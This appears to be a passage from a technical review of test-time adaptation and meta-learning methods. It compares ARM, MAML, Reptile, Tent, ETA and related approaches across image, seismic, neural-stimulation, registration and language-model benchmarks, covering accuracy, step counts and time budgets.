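ARM-BN improved on the unadapted model by 11.1 points on CIFAR-10-C, but re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics of an ordinary network, without meta-training, gave 9.6 of those points. Meta-training mattered more on the hardest corruption, where it added 8.6 points, and on handwriting, where re-estimating the statistics alone gained only one point.

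The evidence for a meta-learned initialisation is weaker. On CIFAR-10-C, ARM-LL performed about as well as rotation-based test-time training on average, and both did much worse than re-estimated normalisation. ARM-LL outperformed test-time training by two to three points on Tiny ImageNet-C and handwriting. It learns its loss from the training groups, so it does not need a hand-picked auxiliary task. This is useful when the inputs are not photographs and no good auxiliary task is known.

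The last two rows of the table come from an ablation in which each training batch mixes images from all the groups. With mixed batches, ARM-CML and ARM-LL lost their advantage and fell slightly below the unadapted model on CIFAR-10-C. Suppose some measurable feature averages 0 for one writer and 1 for another. The average over a batch from one writer is close to 0 or 1, which identifies the writer. The average over a batch that mixes the two is always about 0.5, so it gives no information about any particular image, and using it would not lower the training loss.

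Grouped training data alone did not help much either. Two methods that use the groups to learn common features, but do not adapt at test time, scored 69.1% and 70.4% on CIFAR-10-C, about the same as plain training.

The training groups can be hard to obtain. On a set of rotated digits, Zhang and colleagues used an unsupervised model to sort the training images into 12 groups. ARM-CML averaged 95.2% accuracy with these groups, compared with 96.7% with the true rotations and 95.4% for test-time training, which uses no groups. Large test batches matter less. When test images arrived one at a time and the models updated their averages after each one, ARM-CML and ARM-BN came close to their full accuracy within 10 images on the digits and 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C, although they had trained with batches of 50.

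### ARM in the DomainBed tests

Zhang and colleagues chose problems on which they expected adaptation to help. The datasets in DomainBed, a benchmark that tests models on a new domain after training on several others, were not chosen this way. Every method is given the same 20 random hyperparameter trials, and the whole study is repeated three times. The first version compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, which required training 45,900 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that plain training on the pooled data matched or beat the best published results. On PACS, which combines photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. One of the nine algorithms used MAML to simulate the shift to a new domain during training, but it did not adapt at test time.

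ARM-CML was added to the benchmark later. Zhang and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed plain training and all earlier methods on Colored MNIST, while plain training remained competitive with the best methods on average across the suite. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does, but the relation between colour and label changes from group to group. An adaptive model can use a batch of unlabelled images to work out which colours go with which shapes in the current group and then use both clues, whereas the usual aim is to teach a model to ignore colour.

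The relation between inputs and labels changes here, but the mix of colours and shapes changes with it, so unlabelled data can reveal the change. Zhang and colleagues expect adaptation to help less on most DomainBed datasets, where the relation between image and label is more stable across domains.

The number of groups may be another reason. DomainBed's datasets have three to six domains each, while the ARM experiments used tens to hundreds of groups. For a meta-learner, each group is roughly one training example, and Miranda and colleagues had seen MAML overfit even with 200 training tasks.

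### Adapting with labels: pre-training and fine-tuning

The next three studies update the model on new labelled examples, as MAML's original inner loop does. The natural alternative to meta-learning is therefore ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on those examples. None of the studies measures how well a meta-learned initialisation performs on unlabelled inputs.

Huisman and colleagues set out to explain a result from a 2019 comparison by Chen and colleagues. In that comparison, MAML often beat fine-tuning when the test tasks resembled the training tasks and the network was shallow. With a deeper network or less familiar tasks, the gap narrowed, and fine-tuning sometimes won. Huisman and colleagues fine-tuned by freezing a pre-trained network and training only a new last layer. They compared this method with first-order MAML and Reptile on miniImageNet and on CUB, a set of about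 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. They also trained on each dataset and tested on the other.

Their own experiments did not reproduce the reversal for small networks. With a four-layer network, MAML had the best few-shot accuracy in every setting, including the two that trained and tested on different datasets. Adding layers made MAML's features less useful for telling classes apart, while fine-tuning accuracy tended to improve.

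To compare how varied the features were, they froze each network and trained a new last layer to separate all the test classes at once. Ordinary pre-training gave more varied features by this measure. That only partly explains the 2019 result, because the measure did not predict few-shot accuracy across the three methods. For MAML, higher scores on this measure correlated with lower few-shot accuracy on miniImageNet (−0.77) but with higher accuracy when the network was trained on birds and tested on miniImageNet (+0.90).

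Two further experiments by Huisman and colleagues show how closely MAML fits its training conditions. Replacing its learned last layer with a random one before adaptation lowered accuracy, and additional steps did not recover the loss. Training it with more labelled examples per class lowered its accuracy on tasks with one example per class. MAML seems to learn an initialisation that resists overfitting to a tiny support set, and to lose this property if the training tasks have too many labelled examples.

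Huisman and colleagues also varied the number of inner steps in a one-parameter example. One task had its optimum at 5 and the other at 100, with a long, gentle slope leading to the second. Ordinary training got stuck at the first optimum, where the gradients were much larger. MAML trained with 25 inner steps settled at about 85, from which it could reach both optima. Five steps were not always enough to get past the gentle slope, so the result depended on where training began.

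### Earthquake recordings

In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) varied the amount of data and the size of the network together. The task is to decide whether a five-second ground-motion recording contains an earthquake or only noise. They simulated 243 versions of this task by changing the source of the signal and the structure of the ground, and added real noise with five times the power of each signal. For testing, they set aside 102 versions that networks represented differently from the rest. A second test set used real earthquakes, which differ more from the training data.

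Each network was trained with Reptile, first-order MAML or ordinary training, then fine-tuned on a few labelled recordings for up to 20 rounds. The networks had between 389 and 274,017 parameters.

The meta-learned models usually matched or beat ordinary pre-training in the first five rounds and overfitted less afterwards. Their advantage was largest with small networks and little data, and mostly disappeared as both grew. On the real earthquakes, they matched or beat ordinary pre-training almost throughout. In one simulated case, with the 24,593-parameter network and one labelled recording per class, the model with ordinary pre-training eventually reached a higher accuracy, then lost it by training too long.

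A user cannot easily find that peak, because doing so would take additional labelled recordings for validation, and these are scarce when fine-tuning on one example is necessary. Myren and colleagues' summary comparison uses each method's best accuracy at any point during fine-tuning, so it leaves out the accuracy lost by stopping too late. In practice, the stability of the meta-learned initialisations may matter more than that comparison suggests.

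Neither kind of pre-training always helped. Both did better on real earthquakes than a separate network trained from scratch for each task when the pre-training data were limited to 20 recordings per class and task, and at least five recordings per class were available for fine-tuning. With large amounts of training data, the separate networks did better. On the simulated tests, which were closer to the training data, pre-training usually still did better.

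Myren and colleagues also chose tasks evenly from different clusters to make training more varied. This raised accuracy on the real earthquakes and lowered it on the simulated tests. It helped only where it made the training mixture more like the test data.

### Calibrating a model of brain stimulation

Labels are hard to collect when each one requires a measurement on a living subject. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (Bryan, Muir and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that forecasts how brain activity responds to stimulation, which a future implant could use to choose when to stimulate. The data come from 40 sessions with two macaques, in which light pulses activated neurons and a grid of electrodes recorded the response. The stimulation sites and the number of working electrodes vary between sessions, so the model needs calibration each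 time. Bryan and colleagues call this calibration "test-time adaptation", but it trains on measured responses, which are the correct outputs, so it is closer to fine-tuning than to Tent.

They pre-trained on 20 sessions. For each remaining session, they calibrated on trials from the start and tested on the last 2,500 trials. They repeated this with 20 random splits. In the MAML-based version, the inner loop adapts only a 15-number vector that describes the session, and the outer loop trains the shared model to work well after that adaptation. A control used the same architecture and data but trained everything together with no inner loop.

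R² measures accuracy as the share of the variation in the responses that the forecast explains, where 0 is no better than predicting the average. With 1,000 calibration trials, a model trained only on the session itself had a mean R² of 0.167. Ordinary pre-training raised it to 0.345 and MAML to 0.397, so about three-quarters of MAML's improvement came from having data from other sessions.

Pre-training also made complete failures rarer. At 1,000 trials, 16 of the 40 sessions had an R² below 0.05 without pre-training, compared with one after MAML. With a threshold of 0.15, there were 18 failures without pre-training and seven with either kind of pre-training, so meta-learning was not needed for much of the reduction.

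MAML's lead over training on the session alone shrank as calibration data increased. By 5,000 trials it had almost disappeared (0.424 compared with 0.398), and the difference was not statistically significant. But MAML's lead over ordinary pre-training remained significant at every calibration size that Bryan and colleagues tested.

In this application, MAML needed less data than training a new model but more computing time. Adapting the pre-trained model to 1,000 trials took about 13 minutes, mainly because each session needs its own mapping from electrodes to the shared model. Training a new model on 5,000 trials took about three minutes and gave similar accuracy. Bryan and colleagues consider the extra computing time worthwhile because fewer calibration trials mean less stimulation for the subject.

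At 1,000 trials, the model trained on one session alone was better in eight of the 40 sessions. The study did not test the kind of shift a clinical device would probably encounter, such as calibration at rest followed by use during movement.

### Medical image registration

Image registration again uses updates without labels. The aim is to bend one scan until each point lines up with the same anatomical point in another. In *Meta-Initialization of Implicit Neural Representations to Accelerate Deformable Medical Image Registration*, Zinovev and Sorokin (2026) represent the bending with a small network that takes a position in the scan and returns how far to move it. The network is trained anew for each pair of scans, so the main question is which weights to start from.

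The loss rewards similarity between the warped scan and the fixed one, and penalises rough or folded deformations. Maps of the anatomical regions determine which part of the scan counts towards the loss, but the network does not train on them as labels. This loss is much closer to the real goal than rotation prediction is to object recognition, so further steps generally keep improving the result.

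Zinovev and Sorokin compared a random start with two learned ones on brain scans, using 364 pairs for pre-training and 49 for testing. Reptile took 20 steps on every training pair in each of its 300 rounds. The alternative, STRAINER, is a form of ordinary pre-training: all pairs share the network except its last layer, which is separate for each pair. A new pair then starts from the shared layers and a new last layer, and all of them train. The table gives the Dice score, which measures how well the anatomical regions overlap after alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1:

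| Steps on the new pair | Random start | STRAINER | Reptile | Reptile's lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.607 | 0.634 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.632 | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.068 |
| 32 | 0.714 | 0.727 | 0.734 | 0.020 |
| 64 | 0.743 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.010 |

Reptile's lead shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size within 64 steps. The full procedure takes 1,500 steps, or about a minute, and by then all three initialisations give similar overlap. The random and Reptile initialisations both need about 1,024 steps to reach a score of 0.785.

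Reptile reached the lower target of 0.70 by step 8, STRAINER by step 16 and the random start by step 32. Zinovev and Sorokin checked only at steps that were powers of two, so Reptile's speed-up over the random start is between two and eight times. In absolute terms, it saved about one second per pair.

Reptile's pre-training took 45 hours, so by their estimate it would need about 170,000 pairs to make up that time at that target. STRAINER's took about 40 minutes and would need about 3,700 pairs. Reptile did slightly better at every step count in the table, but it had far more pre-training, so the comparison does not show that meta-learning is better than ordinary pre-training for the same amount of computation.

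One difference remained after 1,500 steps. The deformation still folded over itself in places, which real tissue cannot do. This affected 0.050% of the points in the scan with a random start, 0.026% with Reptile and 0.022% with STRAINER.

The test scans came from the same collection as the training scans. Zinovev and Sorokin did not test a strong distribution shift, but they expect that one could reduce the benefit of either learned initialisation.

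## Experiments with limited steps and limited time

In the registration experiments, Reptile did well when measured by steps but badly when measured by hours, because it needed 45 hours of pre-training to save about a second per pair of scans. Studies of limited adaptation use three kinds of budget, and a method can satisfy one while exceeding another. A step budget limits the gradient steps on each input. A time budget limits how long a prediction may take, including any wait for the previous update to finish. A compute budget limits the total extra work over a deployment, however a method spreads it. In an example from Sreeram and colleagues, a drone that inspects crops can tolerate a delay on any one image, but its battery limits the total computation.

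### Gradient steps per input

*Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) measured the effect of extra steps in a communication game. A sender network receives a target picture among 100 candidates and produces a message from an alphabet of ten symbols. A receiver network has to use the message to pick out the target. The two networks develop their code during training. At test time the candidates look more alike or contain more objects, and the messages become ambiguous.

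The sender gets no feedback from the receiver at test time, but it has its own message-reading module from an earlier stage of training. The method updates only the part of the sender that writes messages, so that this module can better tell the target from the other candidates. This raised accuracy from 43.9% to 71.1% on ImageNet pictures and from 47.6% to 55.9% on drawings of simple shapes.

Samiei and colleagues tried 50 to 300 steps per batch. Accuracy peaked and then declined as steps increased, and smaller learning rates generally needed more steps to do well. They attribute the decline to the sender's reading module, which only approximates the receiver, so a long optimisation produces messages that work for the module but not for the receiver. Wakayama, who analyses step count as shrinkage, gives noise as another reason for a peak, but here the loss itself is slightly wrong, and a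 larger batch would not correct it.

They chose the number of steps without labels, by finding where the reading module's score stopped improving much. They chose the message length similarly, but from scores over the whole test set, which a user who handles inputs one at a time would not have.

On handwritten digits, adapting to each batch raised accuracy from 43.0% with no update to 57.4%, but took about 290 times as long per input (43.8 milliseconds, up from 0.15). Adapting once to the whole unlabelled test set reached 55.5% accuracy and took 4.9 milliseconds per input.

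Performance can peak after only a few update steps. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports experiments on language models that write code, which can be scored by running it. Performance reached 42.5% after two update steps and fell to 36.3% after three. On one task it peaked after a single step and had dropped to 3.1% by the third, on another it peaked at the fourth, and on a third it was already at 100%, so no fixed number of steps suits all of these tasks. Averaged over three runs, the updated models scored 30.6%, while generating 16 answers and keeping the best scored 100%. That comparison is possible only because the user can test the answers.

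A stopping rule can help when the loss is close to the real goal. In forecasting, the true values arrive after a delay, so a model can train on its actual errors. *RG-TTA* (2026) describes a method that takes between 5 and 25 steps per batch and stops once the loss is barely falling. Compared with a fixed 20 steps, this lowered the mean squared error by 12.2% and the running time by 10%. Familiar batches needed five to eight steps, and batches after a sudden change used all 25. With an entropy or rotation loss, the same rule would detect only that the substitute loss had stopped falling.

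The learning rate can matter as much as the number of steps. Huang and colleagues found that TPT, the prompt-tuning method for CLIP, reached 52.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A with a learning rate of 0.01 and 47.4% with 0.05. This 5.3-point gap is slightly larger than the four points TPT gained by taking 20 steps instead of one. TPS, another method in the same study, got nearly all its gain from the first step, and further steps added less than 0.8 points.

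### A stream that does not wait

In the usual evaluation, the next batch arrives only when the model has finished adapting to the last one. Alfarra and colleagues instead used a stream that delivers batches at a constant rate, set to the speed of the fixed model. A method that takes k times as long per batch adapts to only one batch in every k, and the most recently adapted model classifies the others.

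Tent takes three times as long as the fixed model, so it learns from about 260 of the 781 batches in each ImageNet-C corruption. MEMO takes 54 times as long. DDA, which uses an image-generating model to clean up each picture before classification, takes 810 times as long, so the stream ends before it has finished its first batch. The table gives average errors for a ResNet-50 at the highest severity:

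| Method | Error when the stream waits | Error on the constant-speed stream |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Re-estimated normalisation, mixed with training statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| CoTTA | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |
| MEMO | 76.3% | 81.9% |

MEMO and DDA keep no updates, so the unadapted model handles everything they skip, and almost all of their benefit disappears. SAR falls behind Tent because it computes two gradients per update. SHOT, a 2020 method that makes individual predictions confident while keeping the overall mix of classes varied, does slightly better with fewer updates. The effect is larger on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, where SHOT's error was 70.3% when it adapted to every batch and 62.6% when it had to skip some, compared with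 63.8% for the unadapted model.

Skipping updates also helped on a longer stream that ran through all the corruptions without a reset. Three methods that do not filter their inputs, including SHOT and Tent, did badly when they adapted to every batch, probably because they had overfitted to the early corruptions. With a time limit they made fewer updates and became competitive with EATA and SAR, which fits the earlier account of collapse.

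The ranking of methods depends on how much time the stream allows. Alfarra and colleagues slowed the stream down and compared five methods at each speed. EATA was best at every speed. SAR was second best when batches arrived at an eighth of the fixed model's speed or slower, but second worst at half speed or faster. The source model also matters. With a vision transformer, the time limit raised SAR's error more than Tent's, but SAR's error was still lower (54.5% compared with 61.1%).

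They also varied Tent's learning rate on four of the corruptions. The time limit raised the error by about four points at every learning rate. Under the time limit, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0004 lowered the error by about five points, from 60.8% to 55.9%. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore increase a method's error more than the time limit does, and their main comparison uses each method's recommended settings.

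### Tempora: three kinds of time pressure

Sreeram and colleagues object that this protocol understates the disadvantage of slow methods. It assumes that a second copy of the model can classify the skipped batches without adding any delay, but a small device may not have room for that copy. It also rounds delays up. If a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, a method that needs 101 milliseconds misses half of the batches, and so does one that needs 200 milliseconds.

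Their framework, Tempora, measures time in milliseconds and simulates a single model that has to do everything. It covers three situations:

- Batches arrive at a fixed rate, and the model loses any batch it cannot get to. A buffer holds the latest batch until the next one arrives.
- A user sends a new batch as soon as the previous answer arrives, and a correct answer loses value the longer the user waits.
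- The operator allows a fixed amount of extra computing time for the whole stream. When it runs out, the model stops adapting and classifies the rest as it is.

They tested nine adaptation methods on a ResNet-50 with batches of 64 images, on each of the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. With five arrival rates, five levels of user patience and six compute allowances, this gives 16 scenarios and 240 timed comparisons. The model returned to its source state before each corruption. On their graphics card, the fixed model took 38.7 milliseconds per batch, and they set the reference time at 39.9 milliseconds to allow for small variations. At full load, a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds:

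| Method | Time per batch | Batches served | Accuracy on served batches | Accuracy over the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.8 ms | 100% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Re-estimated normalisation | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| DeYO | 129.7 ms | 31.8% | 45.0% | 14.3% |
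| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

The methods that use gradients took 2.4 to 4.9 times the reference time. They answer almost as quickly as the fixed model, after about 41 milliseconds, then spend the extra time computing the update. The last column, which Sreeram and colleagues call the method's utility, is the product of the two columns before it. For ETA this is 0.410 × 45.6% = 18.7%, barely above the fixed model. To match the 30.8% from re-estimated normalisation, ETA would need 30.8/0.410 ≈ 75% accuracy on the batches it serves, far more than any method achieves on this benchmark. SAR would need 149.5%, so no improvement in its accuracy could make up for its slowness.

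The result depends heavily on the arrival rate. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream as the gap between batches grows:

| Method | 39.9 ms | 56.4 ms | 79.8 ms | 112.8 ms | 159.6 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated normalisation | 30.8% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| ETA | 18.7% | 27.3% | 39.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| CMF | 11.5% | 16.7% | 23.9% | 34.3% | 48.9% |

ETA overtakes re-estimated normalisation once the gap between batches reaches roughly 65 milliseconds. In Sreeram and colleagues' example of shop surveillance at 30 frames per second, the fixed model could handle about 53 cameras at full load. At 65 milliseconds per batch, the same hardware would handle about 33. ETA would therefore be the better choice for an operator with fewer than about 33 cameras, and re-estimated normalisation for one with more.

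The results depend on the details of the simulation even for re-estimated normalisation, which needs little compute. This method takes 1.2 milliseconds longer than the gap between batches at full load. Without the buffer, it would miss the start of every second batch and wait for the next, which would cut the share it serves from 97.2% to 50.1% and its utility from 30.8% to 15.9%.

For the impatient user, Tempora multiplies accuracy by

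1/(1 + d/(T − λ)),

where d is the extra delay, λ is the reference time of 39.9 milliseconds, and T is the total wait at which an answer loses half its value. With T = 50, ETA's extra 57.8 milliseconds leave its answers 15% of their value, so an accuracy of 48.4% becomes a utility of 7.2%. Re-estimated normalisation scores 28.4% and the fixed model 18.2%. ETA takes the lead once T reaches 200 milliseconds. This test is harsh on gradient methods because the user sends the next batch immediately. If requests came with pauses of 60 milliseconds or more, ETA could finish its update during the pause and the user would hardly notice a delay.

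CMF combines input filtering with a rule that pulls the weights back towards the source model. Without a time limit, it was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions. With time limits, it won only 29 of 240 comparisons and did worse than the fixed model in 79. When it lost, its utility was on average 15 points below the winner's. ETA was never the most accurate without a time limit, but it won 103 of the timed comparisons, mostly under moderate limits. Re-estimated normalisation won 55, mostly under tight limits.

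Better source models leave less to gain from adaptation. Sreeram and colleagues repeated the tests with a vision transformer that classifies 55.5% of the corrupted images correctly without any update. At full load, a method would have to serve more than 55.5% of the batches to beat the fixed model, and no gradient method served more than half. SPA, which compares each image with two altered copies, had the highest accuracy with no time limit (70.1%) but scored 12.2% at full load. NEO, which needs no gradients, reached 59.2% and won 81 of 225 timed comparisons.

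Sreeram and colleagues used a single random seed and each method's default settings. Large differences would probably remain after tuning, since a method that serves 20.6% of the batches cannot score more than 20.6%, but smaller ones might not. At 56.4 milliseconds per batch, ETA trails re-estimated normalisation by 4.4 points, and changing Tent's learning rate moved its error by about that much in experiments by Alfarra and colleagues. Most of the timed comparisons also use synthetic corruptions that stay the same throughout a stream, although the extended tests include renditions and newly collected photographs.

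Neither study tested a meta-learned initialisation. The gradient methods in Tempora already take about one step per batch, so an initialisation that needs fewer steps could not make them much faster. It could help only by making that one step more accurate.

### Stopping after one second

The compute allowance gave the most surprising result. The fixed model needs about 31 seconds to process the 781 batches of one corruption. With one second of extra computing time, ETA could adapt to about 18 batches before Tempora froze it. Its accuracy was 33.4% on those batches but 0.1% on the remaining 97% of the stream, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Tent, DeYO, CMF and SAR fell to the same level.

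The cause is in the normalisation layers. During adaptation, these methods normalise each batch with its own mean and variance, and their code discards the averages stored during training. A frozen model normally uses stored averages, so Tempora builds new ones from the test batches, but these are still far from correct after 7 to 18 batches.

Suppose a batch-normalisation layer starts with a stored variance of 1 for a channel whose true variance is 0.01, and moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the variance of each new batch. After 18 batches, the stored value is 0.9¹⁸ × 1 + (1 − 0.9¹⁸) × 0.01 ≈ 0.16. The layer then divides by a standard deviation about four times too large, so the channel's outputs are about four times too small. A ResNet-50 has dozens of these layers in sequence, so their errors compound.

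Two further tests support this explanation. SHOT-IM, a version of SHOT that keeps the averages from training, was 32.2% accurate after freezing. When Sreeram and colleagues let ETA keep those averages too, its utility under the one-second limit rose from 0.5% to 22.7% on impulse noise and from 1.6% to 66.5% on brightness. The vision transformer has no batch normalisation, and none of the methods tested on it collapsed in this way.

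The collapse therefore came from how the adapted model was frozen, and does not show that the first 18 updates were harmful. It would probably not have occurred if the frozen model had kept normalising each batch with that batch's statistics, which takes about one millisecond per batch. But an operator who stops adaptation to save power could run into this problem, and it would not show up in a benchmark that always adapts to the end.

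With a larger allowance, stopping early works well:

| Method | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s | 32 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.9% | 1.7% | 29.2% | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| SHOT-IM | 32.2% | 35.3% | 37.2% | 40.5% | 42.8% |
| Re-estimated normalisation | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

Eight seconds is enough for ETA to update on roughly the first 140 batches, or 18% of the stream, and the frozen model then does almost as well as one that adapts throughout. This depends on the corruption staying the same. If the stream changed from fog to noise after the updates had stopped, the model would still be adjusted for fog.

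### Deciding when to adapt

With a fixed allowance, all the updates happen at the start, whether or not they are useful there. An alternative is to decide for each batch whether to update. EATA's filter is a simple example, but it does not always save time. Sreeram and colleagues found that ETA took as long per batch as Tent, because their software also computed gradients for the rejected images. ETA's advantage over Tent in their tests therefore came from better updates rather than fewer calculations.

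Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, use a few correct labels to decide whether to adapt the model. For each batch, their controller, PORTAL, has several candidate predictions, such as those of the unchanged model and those made with re-estimated normalisation. It obtains labels for a few images and checks every candidate against each label. It selects images on which the candidates disagree, because labels for the others would not show which candidate is better.

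PORTAL stops requesting labels when the remaining ones could not change which candidate it chooses. Suppose that, among images where the leading candidate predicts "dog" and its rival predicts "cat", the labels so far are six dogs, one cat and three other animals. With three labels left, the rival could reach at most four correct answers, so PORTAL stops. With six left, the rival could still overtake the leader. PORTAL also stops when the possible gain is worth less than the price of a label. In one test with four candidates, it used 140 labels per stream and reached 59.35% accuracy, while a rule that waited for high confidence used 393 labels and reached 59.39%.

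PORTAL's clearest benefit was avoiding a loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs and tested it on PACS, which also contains artwork. When the images arrived sorted by class, combining re-estimated normalisation with predictions on mirrored copies reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%. PORTAL reached 51.3%, only 0.4 points above the unadapted model.

The next comparison holds one alternative prediction rule fixed on each dataset. It gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from always using the alternative and from using it only on batches selected with the help of labels:

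| Dataset | Always use the alternative | Use it on selected batches |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | −11.3 | −0.4 |
| PACS | −5.8 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-C | +1.4 | +0.6 |

Selection turned a loss into a gain on PACS. On VLCS it removed most of the loss, but never adapting would still have been slightly better. On ImageNet-C, always using the alternative was better than selecting. Similarly, on CIFAR-10-C a fixed rule reached 79.7% with no labels, while PORTAL reached 79.3% with about 612 labels. A selector can add little when one rule is reliably good for a stream.

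Close candidates are also hard to tell apart. On images with changed brightness or JPEG compression, a choice between two good rules based on 75 randomly sampled labels was still wrong 24% to 39% of the time. Old labels can mislead too. In a simulated stream where the correct labels suddenly changed but the candidates' predictions did not, a selector that weighted all past labels equally stopped requesting new ones and kept its old choice, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving older labels less weight raised accuracy after the change to 67.7%.

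PORTAL saves labels and avoids bad updates, but it does not save much computation, because it needs every candidate's predictions before it can choose. Choosing well for the current batch also does not guarantee a good state for the next one. When Zhang and colleagues compared keeping an update with undoing it, keeping it raised accuracy on the current batch by 0.23 points but lowered accuracy on the next by 0.20 points.

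The labels may be more useful for training than for choosing between candidates. When Zhang and colleagues used 393 labels per PACS stream for both purposes, training a correction to the classifier's outputs, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 72.6%. Because this method trains on labels, the fairest comparison would be ordinary fine-tuning on the same images.

Other work limits the number of updates. *Adapt Only When It Pays* (2026) gives a forecasting model a hard limit on updates and uses them where its recent errors have most harmed the decisions that depend on the forecasts. In the experiments, this helped in some cases but not in others. *WISE-ATTA* updates on every batch but requests labels only for selected ones. It remained competitive when it skipped the updates on unlabelled batches.

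## Language models updated on each prompt

A language model can already adapt to a prompt through in-context learning, so updating it at test time is worth the extra computation only if it improves on that. A prompt also contains more to learn from than an unlabelled photograph. It may include worked examples with correct answers, a long document in which every next word serves as a label, or a problem whose solution a program can check.

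### Worked examples as training data

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, train a model on the solved examples in a prompt before it answers the unsolved one. For K solved examples, the method has five steps:

1. Take one example out of the prompt and treat it as a question, with the other K − 1 as worked examples. Repeating this for every example gives K practice tasks in the same format as the real one.
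2. Make more practice tasks by reordering the worked examples. In picture puzzles, also rotate, flip or recolour all the grids, which leaves the underlying rule intact.
3. Train a small set of added weights on the practice tasks.
4. Answer the real question with the updated model, keeping all K examples in the prompt.
5. Discard the added weights before the next task.

A puzzle with four examples gives four practice tasks, each with three worked examples. Those three can appear in six orders, which makes 24 tasks, and ten variants of the grids would make 240. The method uses at most 250 tasks per puzzle, so two passes over them in batches of two take at most 250 gradient steps.

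The added weights come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 64, B and A together have about 524,000 entries, 3% as many as W.

These examples include correct answers, which most vision methods lack. The gradient therefore comes from the task itself, and the update doesn't need an auxiliary loss that aligns with the task. The remaining risk is overfitting to a handful of examples, which Wakayama's analysis of step counts addresses. The update resembles MAML's labelled inner loop, but it starts from an ordinary model, trained to do well before any update.

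### ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of input and output grids that follow one hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts to produce the exact output for a new input. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on synthetic puzzles, then tried variants of the update on 80 real ones, using a model with one billion parameters:

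| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no update | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Training on single input–output pairs instead of practice prompts | 18 |
| No rotations, flips or other transformations | 13 |
| One set of added weights shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| No loss on the answers of the worked examples | 26 |

The paper reports its main scores as percentages, but it describes a loss of 16 puzzles as a 55% drop, which is correct only if the scores are counts of puzzles. The sixfold improvement therefore comes from testing a small model on a small sample of 80 puzzles, which were also used to tune the learning rate and the number of passes.

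The transformations help at prediction time too. The model answers rotated, flipped and reordered copies of the puzzle, the method undoes each transformation, and a two-stage vote chooses the final two answers. On the full public validation set of 400 puzzles, the reported gain combines the updates with this voting:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, no update | 18.3% |
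| The same model with updates and voting | 47.1% |
| BARC's neural model with BARC's own test-time updates | 39.3% |
| BARC's neural model with Akyürek and colleagues' updates and voting | 53.0% |
| The 53.0% system combined with BARC's program-writing model | 61.9% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 82.8% |

BARC is a system another team developed at about the same time. Updating multiplied the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 2.6, compared with six for the smaller model. The combined system's score fell to 47.5% on a semi-private set of puzzles. The public puzzles may have been in the models' training data, and Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private puzzles may also differ more from that data.

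These results show how much a weaker model can gain from a few labelled examples, but language models can do better on ARC, as OpenAI's o3 scored well above the updated models. Updating is also slow, with training and prediction for 100 puzzles taking about 12 hours on one graphics card, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

### The same examples in the prompt and in the weights

Akyürek and colleagues compared test-time training with in-context learning on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied language tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 40.9% accuracy with no examples, 50.5% with ten labelled examples of each task in the prompt, and 57.8% when it also trained on those examples.

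The format of the practice tasks accounts for most of the gain. Training on the ten examples as separate questions and answers reached 51.5%, barely better than in-context learning. Practice prompts seem to help more because they improve the model's use of the worked examples. Training repeatedly on one fixed ordering reached 55.7%, so reordering the examples added about two points. A single set of weights trained on all the tasks together did better than separate weights for each task, the opposite of the result on ARC. Akyürek and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which differ between BIG-Bench Hard tasks, whereas ARC puzzles all look alike to the model and their gradients may conflict.

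Updating raised accuracy by at least two points on 12 of the 27 tasks, and by 20 to 50 points on some of these, including matching brackets. Accuracy fell by at least two points on two tasks, including Boolean expressions, where it fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Evaluating such an expression takes several steps of calculation, which the model does not learn from examples of the answers.

The two conditions use the same labels but different amounts of computing time. Each task's added weights were used for about 240 test questions, which spreads out the training computation, whereas someone asking a single question would need all of it for one answer. The models also answered without writing out their reasoning, so the comparison does not show whether spending the same computation on longer reasoning would have helped as much.

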